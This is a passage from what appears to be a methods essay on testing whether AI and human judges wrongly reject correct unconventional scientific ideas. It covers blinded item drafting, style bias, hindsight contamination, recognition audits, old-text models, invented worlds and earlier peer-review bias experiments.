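3. The editor lists every argument in the file, including bad ones and failed predictions, and notes roughly how much space each one took up.
4. A writer who does not know the outcome drafts the item from the file. Every item follows the same plan, and the weak arguments keep their share of the space.
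5. A specialist corrects errors of fact, writes down two ways in which the opposite result could have come about, and checks that the draft leaves both open.
6. Several new readers guess from the text alone whether the idea succeeded, and underline whatever persuaded them. The tester sets aside the guesses of anybody who recognises the case.
7. The writer rewords passages where readers underlined the tone or choice of words, but leaves the evidence they underlined alone.

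Step 7 matters because a writer who kept revising until nobody could guess the outcome would delete whatever made the idea worth believing. The phrases a reader underlines may be evidence, such as "the deaths spread outwards from single trees", or wording that merely gives away the outcome, such as "meticulous".

The procedure is weakest at step 3, because the editor knows the ending and may overlook an argument that turned out not to matter. A tester could check for this by supplying false outcomes, as Fischhoff did. Two people who do not know the case read the original file. The tester tells one that the idea succeeded and the other that it failed, and asks each to mark the ten most important facts. If a fact appears on only one list, its importance may depend on the ending, so the editor should give it as much space as it has in the original. The tester should tell both people the truth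 afterwards.

It will be easy to find a writer who does not know the outcome of a forgotten grant proposal, but nearly impossible for a famous idea such as continental drift. For famous ideas, the tester may have to use a writer from a distant field, and should record whether that person recognised the idea. This difficulty is another reason to keep the results for famous ideas separate.

### An example: RNA that cuts itself

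In the early 1980s, Thomas Cech's laboratory found that an RNA molecule from *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled pond organism, can cut a stretch out of itself and join the loose ends without help from a protein. Biologists had believed that cells need proteins called enzymes for such reactions. Cech later recalled that his wording outraged enzyme specialists. Campanario reports that when Cech and Brenda Bass sent *Nature* a paper on the subject, all three referees strongly criticised the terms "catalysis" and "enzyme-like". The paper appeared in 1984, and Cech shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1989.

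The table below gives two drafts of the item. They simplify the science, and a tester would have to check each detail against the original papers.

| Part | Leaking draft | Better draft, item date 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Thomas Cech and his colleagues made a startling discovery. | One laboratory makes the following argument. |
| Claim | *Tetrahymena* RNA is a ribozyme, which catalyses its own splicing. | In one single-celled organism, an RNA molecule cuts a stretch out of itself and joins the loose ends, with no protein taking part. |
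| For | Careful controls ruled out contamination, and the RNA proved to have a binding site for guanosine. | The reaction continues after the laboratory removes all the protein it can detect. It also occurs in RNA copied in a test tube from a gene grown in bacteria. It requires a small molecule, guanosine, and close relatives of guanosine work less well or not at all. |
| Against | Enzymologists clung to the dogma that all enzymes are proteins. | Every known enzyme contains protein. A trace of protein may have escaped detection. Each RNA molecule acts on itself, once, whereas an enzyme acts on many molecules in turn. |

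Someone who has never studied biology could still guess the outcome from the leaking draft. The words "discovery", "ruled out" and "proved" imply that the claim was right, and "clung to the dogma" implies that the critics lost. "Ribozyme" is now the textbook name for an RNA that works like an enzyme. The title of the 1984 paper would be no safer, because it contains "self-splicing", "*Tetrahymena*" and "biological catalysis by RNA".

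The leaking draft also leaves out the critics' best argument. Chemists define a catalyst as something that speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. This RNA changes itself, so the referees may have had a fair complaint about the word even if they were too sceptical about the finding. In December 1983 another team reported that a different RNA could cut many molecules one after another. That result resolved much of the complaint, so an item dated 1984 would have to include it and would be considerably easier to judge.

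The better draft also has a problem, because it avoids the two terms the referees attacked. A judge might accept that the RNA cuts itself but object, as the referees did, to calling it enzyme-like. The tester could add the sentence "The laboratory calls this catalysis" to a second version and give the two versions to different judges. If the second version gets many more rejections, the judges are objecting at least partly to the word.

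Murray Gell-Mann had to call his particles "new unstable particles" after *Physical Review* objected to both "curious particles" and "strange particles". But the referees also disputed part of his physics, so an item that changed only the name would still contain a real disagreement.

### What a fair judge loses

A judge who has studied molecular biology will still recognise the idea in the better draft, and an AI model is even more likely to do so. The tester could disguise it further by calling the RNA "a chain-like molecule" and guanosine "a small helper molecule". But then the judge could no longer use what chemists knew about RNA in 1983, such as whether it can fold into a shape that would hold another molecule in place. A judge might reject this version only because it left out the information needed to assess the idea.

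Most removals lose some information the judge could use. An exact measurement can identify a paper, but it also gives the size of the effect. The writer can often replace it with a ratio, such as "three times as dense as the critics expected". The writer can also replace the name of a species with the name of a broader group. Removing later terms loses the least, because nobody had those terms at the item date.

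The author's name is harder to dismiss as evidence. In *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) models reputation as the probability that an author's paper is correct. Readers in the model have too little time to check everything, so they trust authors with high reputations, ignore those with low ones and check the papers of those in between. On that view, a chemist in 1966 had some reason to take polywater seriously just because Deryagin headed a laboratory at a well-known institute. A test that hides this fact would therefore withhold evidence that chemists at the time could use.

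A judge today can infer more from a famous name than anyone could at the time. The referees in 1984 knew Cech as a biochemist with a good record, but today's judge knows he won a Nobel Prize. If the author's record matters, the item can give that record as of the item date, such as the laboratory's several years of work on the same molecule. The matched wrong idea would then need a similar sentence.

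To estimate how much evidence the rewriting removed, a tester can have one group of specialists read the original paper and another read the item, then ask both groups how strongly the evidence supports the claim. Hindsight will probably inflate both groups' answers for a vindicated idea, but by similar amounts, so the difference between them is still informative. If readers of the original give a median of 60 percent and readers of the item give 35, the writer has cut something important and should restore it, even if that makes the case easier to recognise.

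### Style

Rewriting changes the wording of every item, and AI judges are sensitive to wording. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this sensitivity with SciStyleBench, a benchmark released in August 2026. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3, an AI model, write 600 ideas from machine-learning conference papers in 15 versions each. Some versions change only the presentation, for example by adding visionary language, claiming more certainty or stressing novelty. Others change the content by removing the idea's support, adding a logical flaw or adding useful detail. AI judges then scored the versions for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity.

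The measure of style bias comes down to a simple average:

style bias = average of | score of the restyled version − score of a plain paraphrase |

The published formula also subtracts the score of a third, plain version from both terms, but that score cancels out. Four general-purpose models had an average style bias of 0.566. Clarity scores changed the most, by 1.185, but this is hardly a fault, since a wordy version may really be less clear. Some of the average bias may be noise, because a judge that gave the same text different scores on different occasions would also appear biased.

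The judges were not very good at noticing changes in content. They scored the version with better content higher in only 50.4 percent of pairs, and in 55.4 percent when the weaker version also had more persuasive packaging. These results are somewhat better than chance, because ties count as failures and some judges may have produced many ties. Without any background literature, Qwen3.5-4B preferred the better content 86 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-8B only 2 percent. All the judges were weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may do better.

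A judge can have a low style bias and still judge ideas badly. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, had a style bias of just 0.078 when it also received literature from the idea's field, but it never scored the better content higher. It probably gave nearly everything the same score.

Asking judges to allow for style barely helped. With the instruction, they recognised the better content in 55.1 percent of pairs, and their style bias rose slightly, to 0.581. Ji and colleagues had more success with a small trained model that describes an idea's style to the judge before the judge scores it. This raised recognition of better content to 75.9 percent and lowered style bias to 0.501. It would be simpler to write all the items in the same plain style. If the original author was very confident, the item can say so ("the investigator considers the matter settled") without adopting a confident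 tone.

Plain rewriting can also change an idea by accident. People checked 240 of the restyled versions and found that 92.5 percent had kept the scientific content, but only 87.5 percent of the most heavily hyped ones had. At the overall rate, a test with 160 items would contain about 12 whose content had changed, enough to matter if most of them were in one group. The specialist in step 5 should therefore compare each finished item with the original paper, not just with the editor's file.

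It also helps to have a second writer write another version of each item, and to use different judges or separate sessions for the two versions. Suppose a judge rejects 50 percent of the vindicated ideas in one wording and 42 percent in the other, while its rejection rate for correct conventional ideas stays at 40 percent. Its resistance score is then 10 points or 2 points, depending on who wrote the items, and the tester should report both scores.

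## Keeping AI judges from using what they already know

Removing names and later terms works only on a judge who would have recognised an idea by those labels alone. A language model has usually been trained on text about the idea itself. An item on continental drift can leave out Wegener and Pangaea, but it still has to claim that the continents were once joined, and every current model has been trained on text saying that they were. Other vindicated ideas have the same problem, because an idea is usually in the textbooks by the time a field accepts it. A model can also recognise an idea as correct without having been trained on anything about the dispute. One trained on nothing about Howard Temin's critics would still have learned that some viruses copy their RNA into DNA.

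In the small trial that included the quasicrystal dispute, a 20-billion-parameter model's performance fell to the level of guessing once the experimenters renamed every identifier. Thorough renaming may therefore be enough for some models and some items. But a fair item must keep the details a judge needs, such as the role of guanosine in the RNA that cuts itself, and a stronger model could recognise the case from those details.

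### How recognition distorts the scores

Suppose a judge that knows none of the outcomes would accept 55 percent of right unconventional ideas and 25 percent of wrong ones. Its d', the measure of sensitivity, is 0.80, where 0 would mean that it cannot tell the two groups apart. Now suppose that it recognises a share r of the items in each group and answers all of those correctly. The tester sees these rates:

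right ideas accepted = r + (1 − r) × 0.55

wrong ideas accepted = (1 − r) × 0.25

| Share recognised | Right ideas accepted | Wrong ideas accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 25% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 64% | 20% | 1.20 |
| 40% | 73% | 15% | 1.65 |
| 60% | 82% | 10% | 2.20 |

If the judge recognises 40 percent of the items, its d' doubles and its false rejection rate falls from 45 to 27 percent. It would still dismiss 45 percent of correct unconventional ideas in new research, where it has no outcomes to remember.

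Recognition can also hide resistance completely. Suppose the same judge would reject 15 percent of correct conventional ideas, so its true resistance is 45 − 15 = 30 points. If it recognises 40 percent of both the vindicated and the conventional ideas, the tester measures 27 − 9 = 18 points. If it recognises 70 percent of the vindicated ideas, which popular histories often retell, but only 10 percent of the conventional ones, both rejection rates are 13.5 percent and the measured resistance is zero. If those two recognition rates were swapped, the measured resistance would be 36 points. The tester therefore needs to know how often the judge recognises items in each group, because an overall rate would not show whether the measured resistance is too high or too low.

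### Telling the model to ignore later knowledge

The easiest remedy is to put an instruction before each item, such as "Use only what was known by the end of 1930." Fischhoff's students could not ignore an outcome they had read, and language models cannot reliably do so either.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compares pretended ignorance with real ignorance in nine models, using 470 settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The instructions gave each model a cutoff date earlier than any of the answers. A model really did not know the answers to questions settled after its training data ended, but it had to pretend not to know the others. If pretending worked, a model would do equally well on both kinds of question, provided they were equally hard. The paper concludes that pretending does not work.

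Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, measured how often models reveal an outcome they are supposed not to know. They asked about events while setting the knowledge cutoff 1, 14 or 30 days before each event. On average, GPT-5.4 gave the real outcome 22 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 21 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 42 percent.

Some of these answers may be forecasts rather than memories, because the measure counts any answer that matches the outcome, and a well-informed guess made the day before an event is often right. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 50 percent one day before the event to 7 percent thirty days before, which is consistent with many of the one-day answers being good guesses. Gemini's rate fell only from 44 to 41 percent, which looks more like memory.

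Ding and colleagues found that the instruction "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" worked better than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and that both worked better before the question than after it. A tester should therefore use the first wording and put it before the question. The findings also suggest that the models respond to the phrasing and do not check each fact against the date.

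Historical items have cutoffs decades before the model's training, which might make it easier for the model to pretend not to know what happened later. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with a cutoff that should have made it answer no. A plain instruction to respect the cutoff worked 67 percent of the time when the cutoff was the year of the event and 75 percent when it was nine years earlier, so an earlier cutoff seems to help only a little.

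It is harder for a model to judge an idea without using later knowledge than to deny knowing about a later event, because that knowledge can affect a verdict without appearing in it. If a model says continental drift was 90 percent likely in 1930, nobody can tell from the number whether knowledge of plate tectonics affected it. In the closest experiment, Asai and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that never mention the later event, although it affects the answer. The table shows how often each model gave the answer that was right at the cutoff.

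| Model | Plain instruction | With step-by-step reasoning | With recall prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 25% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39% | 33% | 59% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 61% | 70% |

The recall prompts make the model state its cutoff in one short sentence, then list relevant facts from before that date with their years. They helped all three models, but the best model still failed on three questions in ten. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step halved its success rate, perhaps because reasoning brings up related facts from after the cutoff. This is a problem for a test of judgement, which needs the judge to think about the evidence. All three models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the size of the effect may have changed.

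Training can reduce a model's use of later knowledge more than instructions can. Ding and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write critiques of sample answers that identified each fact from after the cutoff and explained why it was inadmissible. They then trained two small Qwen models to produce such critiques. The rate of revealing outcomes fell from 77 to 0.75 percent for the smaller model and from 70 to 5.8 percent for the larger one. When the models wrote encyclopedia-style summaries, however, the share of facts from after the cutoff fell only from 22 to 14 percent for the smaller model and from 23 to 12 percent for the larger one.

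The training also changes the judge, so a tester who wants to know whether a company's grading model resists new ideas would be testing a retrained version of it. The training rewards a model for identifying later facts in an answer, so it might not correct a "90 percent" given without explanation. A model told to ignore an outcome might also overcorrect and mark down every idea it recognizes as right, which would look exactly like resistance to new ideas.

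### Asking what the model recognises

A tester can instead ask the model which ideas it recognises and leave those out. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of audit on SciLaws-Bench, a September 2026 benchmark in which models look for formulas that fit scientific data. They checked how many of the published formulas a model could write down from memory.

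In this "cold-recall" audit, the model sees the quantity to predict and the input variables, with their symbols, units and typical ranges, but no data, citation or text from the paper. It then writes the standard formula five times. GPT-4.1 grades each answer by comparing its form with that of the published formula, ignoring the values of fitted constants. The model counts as recalling the formula if at least three of the five answers match. Five scientists checked a sample of GPT-4.1's decisions, and their majority view agreed with 89 percent of them.

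The 14 models recalled the formula in 31.7 percent of cases across 118 problems. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, 44 percent, and GPT-4o mini the fewest, 15 percent. Eleven formulas were recalled by all 14 models, and 46 by none. To check the method, Huang and colleagues ran the same audit on ten OpenAI models using textbook physics formulas. Those models recalled 59 percent of the textbook formulas and 28 percent of the ones in SciLaws-Bench, so the audit's results reflect how familiar a formula is. The audit also shows how much a model can retrieve from a description with no author, title or date.

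An audit for the test of judgement could work like this:

1. The judge gives its verdict on an item before anybody asks whether it recognises the idea.
2. In five fresh sessions, the tester shows the same item and asks what the idea is usually called, who proposed it and what became of it.
3. In five more sessions, the tester shows only the claim and the item date, with the argument and evidence removed, and asks how probable the claim is.
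4. An item counts as recognised if at least three answers in step 2 identify the idea or its fate, or if the model is nearly certain of the right answer in step 3.
5. The tester reports the results with and without the recognised items.

Step 3 is for cases where a model has learned a fact but not its history. A model might fail to identify the 1983 item on self-cutting RNA and still assign a 98 percent probability, without being shown any evidence, to the claim that RNA can cut itself. The step will also remove some claims that anyone at the item date would have found obvious, but those make poor test items anyway.

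Even so, a model may know an idea that it fails to name. A model that names the idea in two of five tries counts as ignorant under the three-in-five rule. A model may also recall something from the full item that it would not recall from a bare question. In another part of SciLaws-Bench, models could run simulated experiments in worlds built on variants of the published formulas. For the 46 problems where no model had recalled the formula unaided, the models still arrived at the published form 61 percent of the time. The audit cannot show whether they worked it out from the results or the results reminded them of it.

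Recognised items that the audit misses can still inflate the judge's score considerably. Suppose the judge in the first table recognises 40 items out of 100, divided evenly between right and wrong ideas, and the audit catches 25 of them. The judge still recognises 15 of the remaining 75, or 20 percent. Its d' on those 75 is 1.20, which is well below the uncorrected 1.65 but still 50 percent above the true 0.80. Sorting the remaining items by how many of the five tries identified them may reveal leftover recognition. If the judge accepts a much larger share of the vindicated ideas it named once or twice than of those it never named, memory is probably still affecting its judgements.

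Dropping the items a judge recognises also changes the sample. It removes the famous disputes first, leaving obscure ones that may be easier or harder to judge. Different models will recognise different items, so a comparison of two judges should use only the items that neither recognised. With 40 vindicated ideas to start from, that could leave too few to support a conclusion.

### Models trained only on old texts

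A model trained only on text from before 1931 cannot have learned that geologists later accepted continental drift. Several models with similarly early cutoffs now exist. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on texts from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of them books from Harvard's library. Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis produced GPT-1900, a 3.3-billion-parameter model intended to contain no information from after 1900.

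Keeping later text out of a model's training data is difficult. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* says that the project's standard base model includes some data from after 1900, and describes a stricter version that starts from a clean base and is then trained on filtered physics texts. An early version of Talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. The 13-billion-parameter version contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in through modern introductions and footnotes in old books, and through documents with the wrong date.

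Makers of these models check for leaks in two main ways. The first is to measure how surprising short descriptions of dated events are to the model, much as the BrainBench researchers did with abstracts. If a model was trained only on text from before its cutoff, later events should be more surprising to it on average. Luo and colleagues found this pattern in TypewriterLM and two other old-text models, but for Llama 3.1, an ordinary modern model, events from all periods were about equally surprising. However, an average over hundreds of events would not reveal a handful of leaked facts.

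The second check therefore asks about events directly. For each of 1,744 events, the model had to say what happened and in what year.

| Model | Events before the cutoff recalled | Events after the cutoff recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM (best version) | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% |

The last column is reassuring for Talkie. The result is less reassuring under a looser standard that ignores the year, since Talkie then knew 0.9 percent of the later events. The column means much less for the other two models, because a model that can recall only 6 percent of the events before its cutoff would probably not recall many later ones even if its training data had included them.

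Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to publications issued in volumes over many years. The library's records gave the year each series began, so later volumes passed the date filter. This particularly matters for tests of scientific ideas, because many scientific journals of the 1960s began in the 19th century. Before using an old-text model on an item about continental drift, a tester should ask it several questions about the sea floor and magnetic stripes to check for leaks.

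Modern influence can also enter when developers teach a model to answer questions. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate Talkie's answers during training, and acknowledge that this makes its behaviour less true to the period. An earlier version answered in lists after this training. If the rating model also gave higher ratings to answers that fit modern science, Talkie could pick up some hindsight even with no modern documents in its training data. TypewriterLM's developers were stricter, training it on answers that used only words from a pre-1913 source passage and a short list of common words such as "the".

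The greater problem is that these models are weak. On difficult multiple-choice questions in school science, TypewriterLM scored 28 percent and Talkie 36 percent, while guessing would score roughly 25. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 52 percent. Some of the gap comes from unfamiliar language. When Luo and colleagues rewrote another test in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 percent and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66 to 54. Items for an old-text model should therefore use the prose of its period. But a model that struggles with school science can hardly weigh Jeffreys's objections to continental drift. If it rejected the idea, the tester would learn little about what a much stronger model would do.

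Stronger models trained on old text may come. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues were training one at the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and estimated that they could collect enough text for one about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Even that would be far behind current judges. The available cutoffs also don't suit many items. Levine and colleagues stopped at 1930 because most later works are still under copyright in the United States. Luo and colleagues mention other families of models with cutoffs from 1900 to 1963 and from 2000 to 2024, the largest with 4 billion parameters. Helium-3, gene targeting and self-cutting RNA all fall between 1963 and 2000.

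The best use of an old-text model may be to estimate how much a modern one gains from hindsight. Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of Talkie with the same design and amount of computation, but trained it on web pages. The two models perform similarly on basic language and arithmetic. Suppose that, on items dated 1930, Talkie accepts 40 percent of the vindicated ideas and its twin accepts 60 percent, while both accept the same share of ideas about an invented world. The 20-point gap would be a rough estimate of how much later knowledge raises acceptance at that level of ability. A stronger model stores more knowledge, so its gain could well be larger.

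### Invented worlds

The orchard item was safe from contamination because its valley, insect and dying trees are made up. A tester can go further and invent the laws of nature. Zhang (2026) did this in July with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*. Each model read 10 to 12 everyday observations from an invented world and had to find its rules, restate them precisely, predict new cases and review its own work. The models could not use words such as "force" or "energy" when they might bring in real physics. Each model tried each world five times.

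| World | Main rule | Attempts passed |
|---|---|---|
| F = mv | Force sets a body's speed, whereas in real physics it sets its acceleration | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotelian | Bodies move towards their natural place, and heavier ones fall faster | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | Every measurable quantity shrinks by 1 percent a second | 0 of 15 |

The models kept using real physics in their answers. In the first world, Gemini reverted to the ordinary law of motion in four out of five attempts. In Decay World, the models never got the direction of a change wrong, but 23 of their 60 numerical predictions had the wrong size, usually because they had used an ordinary physical relation. When an attempt contained an error and the model reviewed its own work, it reported no errors at least two-thirds of the time.

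Zhang tested whether models can find rules, and judging somebody else's idea may be easier. But the leaks show that knowledge of real science, which usually helps a judge with historical items, can count against the right answer in an invented world, such as one where F = mv. A judge that rejected the correct theory there might be defending real physics, and the tester would wrongly record resistance to the invented world's experts. A safer approach is to invent facts that real science neither supports nor contradicts, such as whether an insect or a windborne spore is killing the trees.

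Huang and colleagues show how to do this with numerical data. For each of their 118 problems, they built a simulator around a new variant of the published formula, for example by adding a term to a formula for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake. The simulator's coefficients and noise come from real data, so the results look natural. Remembering the published formula did not help models find the whole new one. They found it 12 to 13 percent of the time whether or not they had recalled the published one unaided. GPT-6 did best, at 42 percent.

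A tester could turn such simulators into test items about invented disputes. In each item, the experts believe the published law and a critic argues for adding a term to it. The tester includes that term in the simulator for only half of the items, and so knows for certain which ideas are right. The tester can also calculate how strongly the data in each item support the critic, which historians can only estimate for real cases.

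The same data can even appear in two versions, one in which most experts reject the critic's term and one in which most accept it. The gap between the judge's answers then measures the effect of expert opinion alone. A fair judge should show some gap, since expert opinion is evidence. Suppose the item says that experts in this world are right 70 percent of the time, independently of the data shown. The extra term has a starting probability of 50 percent, and the data are four times as likely if it exists. Then

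odds if the experts accept it = 1 × 4 × (0.7 / 0.3) = 9.3, a probability of 90 percent

odds if the experts reject it = 1 × 4 × (0.3 / 0.7) = 1.7, a probability of 63 percent

A judge that goes from 90 to 63 percent has given the experts the right weight, and one that drops to 30 percent has deferred to them too much.

The drawback of invented worlds is that the orthodoxy exists only in a sentence of the test item. A real orthodoxy reaches a model through thousands of papers and textbooks, and perhaps through training that rewarded agreement with them. A judge might easily overrule invented seismologists and still dismiss anyone who contradicts real ones. Invented worlds are therefore better for testing whether a judge can weigh evidence against prevailing opinion than whether it will do so in a field it knows.

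### Results newer than the model

Recent discoveries avoid both problems, because the expert opinion is real and the model has not read the outcome. Zhang mentions an example from geometry. In 1946 Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its internal models had found a counterexample, which nine outside mathematicians helped verify.

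Settled conjectures can fill all four groups of the test, with labels as certain as labels can be. When somebody refutes a conjecture that most experts believed, the conjecture is a wrong conventional idea and its denial is a right unconventional one. When somebody proves such a conjecture, the conjecture is a right conventional idea and its denial is a wrong unconventional one.

The judge has no argument to assess. Before May 2026 nobody had published a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture, so a judge who gave the conjecture a 5 percent chance of being false had not necessarily reasoned badly. If the item includes the counterexample, the task becomes checking a proof. A compromise is to describe the general approach without the details and ask whether it is worth pursuing. The matched wrong ideas would then have to be approaches that looked equally promising but failed, and mathematicians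 rarely publish those. As with Cantor's proof, success on such items might also be weak evidence of skill at judging conceptual research.

Experimental science is a source of arguments that come with evidence. For *Matter-of-Fact*, Jansen, Hassan and Wang (2025) compiled 8,400 claims based on materials-science papers. A language model wrote the claims in pairs, one that matched a paper's results and one that was false or infeasible. Each claim has a cutoff date, and the judge may use anything published before it. The best result from the three models they tested was 72 percent correct, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Most of these claims are ordinary findings, so a tester would still have to pick out the few that surprised the field.

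The same benchmark shows that a search tool can easily contaminate a clean item. o4-mini was right 71 percent of the time when it could search only for papers older than the one behind the claim, and 90 percent of the time without that date limit. Removing the limit raised Claude Sonnet 3.7's accuracy from 71 to 87 percent. A judge therefore needs either a search tool with a date filter or no search tool.

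Date-limited search can also increase false rejections. With worked examples but no search, Claude Sonnet 3.7 accepted 87 percent of the true claims. When it could also read excerpts from earlier papers, it accepted 64 percent. Its overall accuracy hardly changed because it also rejected more of the false claims, so reading the existing literature seems to have made it stricter in general. The experiment does not show whether this effect was largest for unconventional claims.

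Recent items also stop being useful quickly, because the next generation of models will have trained on text about them. A model's training data can end at a different date from its stated cutoff, so the tester should run the recognition audit here too. An internal OpenAI model produced the counterexample to Erdős's conjecture, and a later OpenAI model could conceivably have trained on it before publication.

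### Using the remedies together

Since no remedy is complete, a tester should combine them and see whether the results agree. The tester can add a cutoff instruction to the historical items and run the recognition audit on them, then use the same question and answer format for a set of simulator items and a smaller set of results from after the model's training. If a judge shows 5 points of resistance on historical items, 25 on simulator items and 30 on recent results, memory has probably hidden most of its resistance on the historical items, although the sets could also differ in difficulty.

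| Remedy | What it removes | What it costs or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff instruction | Some open use of later facts | Almost free, but later knowledge can still shape a verdict, and the judge may overcorrect |
| Training to respect a cutoff | Most direct statements of later outcomes in small models | Needs access to the model, and the tester no longer tests the original judge |
| Dropping recognised items | Ideas the model can name or is sure of without evidence | Fewer and more obscure items, with some recognition left over |
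| Models trained on old texts | Nearly all knowledge of later events | Weak judges, a few leaks, and no suitable cutoff for many items |
| Invented worlds | Any memory of the answer | Real science can mislead the judge, and the orthodoxy is only a sentence |
| Results newer than the model | Knowledge of the outcome, while real expert opinion stays | Few items, soon out of date, and the most certain ones rest on proof |

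## Running the test on people, and what earlier experiments found

People originally rejected the ideas used in this test, which is a reason to test people too. A tester also needs human scores to tell whether an AI judge is more resistant to correct unconventional ideas than the referees it might replace. Researchers have run related experiments since the 1970s.

### Changing the treatment or the result

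Practitioners of alternative medicine often complain that medical journals turn down their research however well they do it. In 2000 Karl Resch, Edzard Ernst and John Garrow published a test of this complaint. They wrote a short, sound report of an invented trial of an appetite suppressant. It had two versions, identical except that one was about hydroxycitrate, which they treated as an orthodox drug, and the other was about homeopathic sulphur. Ernst describes in *Are reviewers biased against unconventional therapies?* how they found 398 reviewers through Medline, a database of medical papers, and sent each one a version at random. The reviewers did not know they were in an experiment.

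About 42 percent of them replied, and 141 forms were usable. The odds of a high rating for importance were about three times as high for the drug as for the homeopathic remedy, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.03 to 8.25, so the real difference could be very small. Ratings on a continuous scale were also higher for the drug, with a median of 67 percent compared with 57 percent for the remedy. Garrow was surprised that the gap was so small, and thought that a good trial of an unconventional treatment would have a good chance of being accepted. Geoff Watts, who interviewed him for *Times Higher Education*, reported that the versions did not differ significantly on any of eight more specific scores, including those for methodology and reliability.

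Saul Green, in *Biased Reviewers?*, objected that the experimenters had not considered whether the unconventional treatment was scientifically valid or had any rationale. If it had neither, distrust was reasonable. Science-Based Medicine's *Prior Probability* argues more generally that when doctors ignore positive evidence for highly implausible treatments, they are making a reasonable, if rough, estimate of probability. Suppose a positive trial result is 16 times as likely when a treatment works as when it doesn't. After such a result, a reviewer who gave the drug a 20 percent chance of working should raise that to 80 percent, while one who gave homeopathic sulphur a 0.1 percent chance should raise it to only 1.6 percent.

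This is a strong objection, but it doesn't fit the scores very well. The importance scale ran from "trivial even if true" to a major contribution to knowledge. If homeopathic sulphur really did suppress appetite, that would matter far more than another diet drug, so a reviewer who merely found it implausible should have lowered the score for reliability, not importance. The significant difference was in importance. But with only 141 forms, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in reliability, and some reviewers may have used the importance scale to give their general opinion of the paper.

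In an earlier experiment, reported in *Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977), 75 journal reviewers assessed manuscripts that described the same procedures but reported positive, negative or mixed results, or none. The reviewers were strongly biased against results that contradicted their own theoretical views, and they agreed poorly with one another. Some of this bias may have been justified, since a reviewer with good evidence for a theory should doubt a single study that contradicts it.

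### Published papers under invented names

For *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, Peters and Ceci (1982) took twelve papers by psychologists at prestigious American departments, one from each of twelve leading journals. They replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", and sent each paper back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed, which ended the review of three papers. The journals rejected eight of the other nine. Sixteen of the 18 referees advised against publication, often because of "serious methodological flaws".

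Armstrong (1982), in *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, described the plan for this experiment to 22 professors as though nobody had carried it out, and asked them to predict the results. On average, they expected the journals to detect 66 percent of the papers and reject 42 percent of those they reviewed. The actual figures were 25 percent and 89 percent.

These journals normally rejected about 80 percent of submissions, and as Armstrong points out, an acceptance rate of one in nine is not significantly different from one in five. If the journals had accepted papers by lottery at their usual rate, they would have taken one or none of the nine about 44 percent of the time. The result could therefore be due to chance rather than to referees looking down on unknown authors, as they did in the later experiment with Vernon Smith's name. Chance would also be an embarrassing explanation, since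 it would make the first acceptance a poor guide to a paper's merit, but it would not be bias against anybody.

Armstrong still thought bias was the better explanation. The one accepted paper had an author with an ordinary-sounding name, Wade Johnston, and came from a real university, North Dakota, though another paper sent from the same university was rejected. He suggested repeating the experiment at journals that hide authors' names, where a high rejection rate could not be due to the names. He also complained that Peters and Ceci had promised some journals confidentiality, so outsiders could not check which papers they had used or what the referees had written.

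*Bias in Peer Review of Forensic Psychiatry Publications* mentions that stronger researchers may tend to work at more prestigious institutions, so even clear evidence of bias would not show that the bias was a mistake. Nothing suggests that the twelve papers were unconventional either. The experiment is mainly useful here as a warning about referees' consistency and the reasons they give.

### Novelty in grant proposals

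Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied a real competition for research ideas on endocrine disease at an American medical school. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers, some from the field and some from outside it, to score proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Each researcher scored 15 randomly assigned proposals out of 150, for a total of 2,130 scores. Evaluators didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it.

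To measure novelty, a librarian gave each proposal keywords from the standard medical list, about 12 on average. The researchers then checked every pair of keywords against 21 million published papers:

novelty = pairs that had never appeared together / all pairs, where N keywords make N(N − 1)/2 pairs

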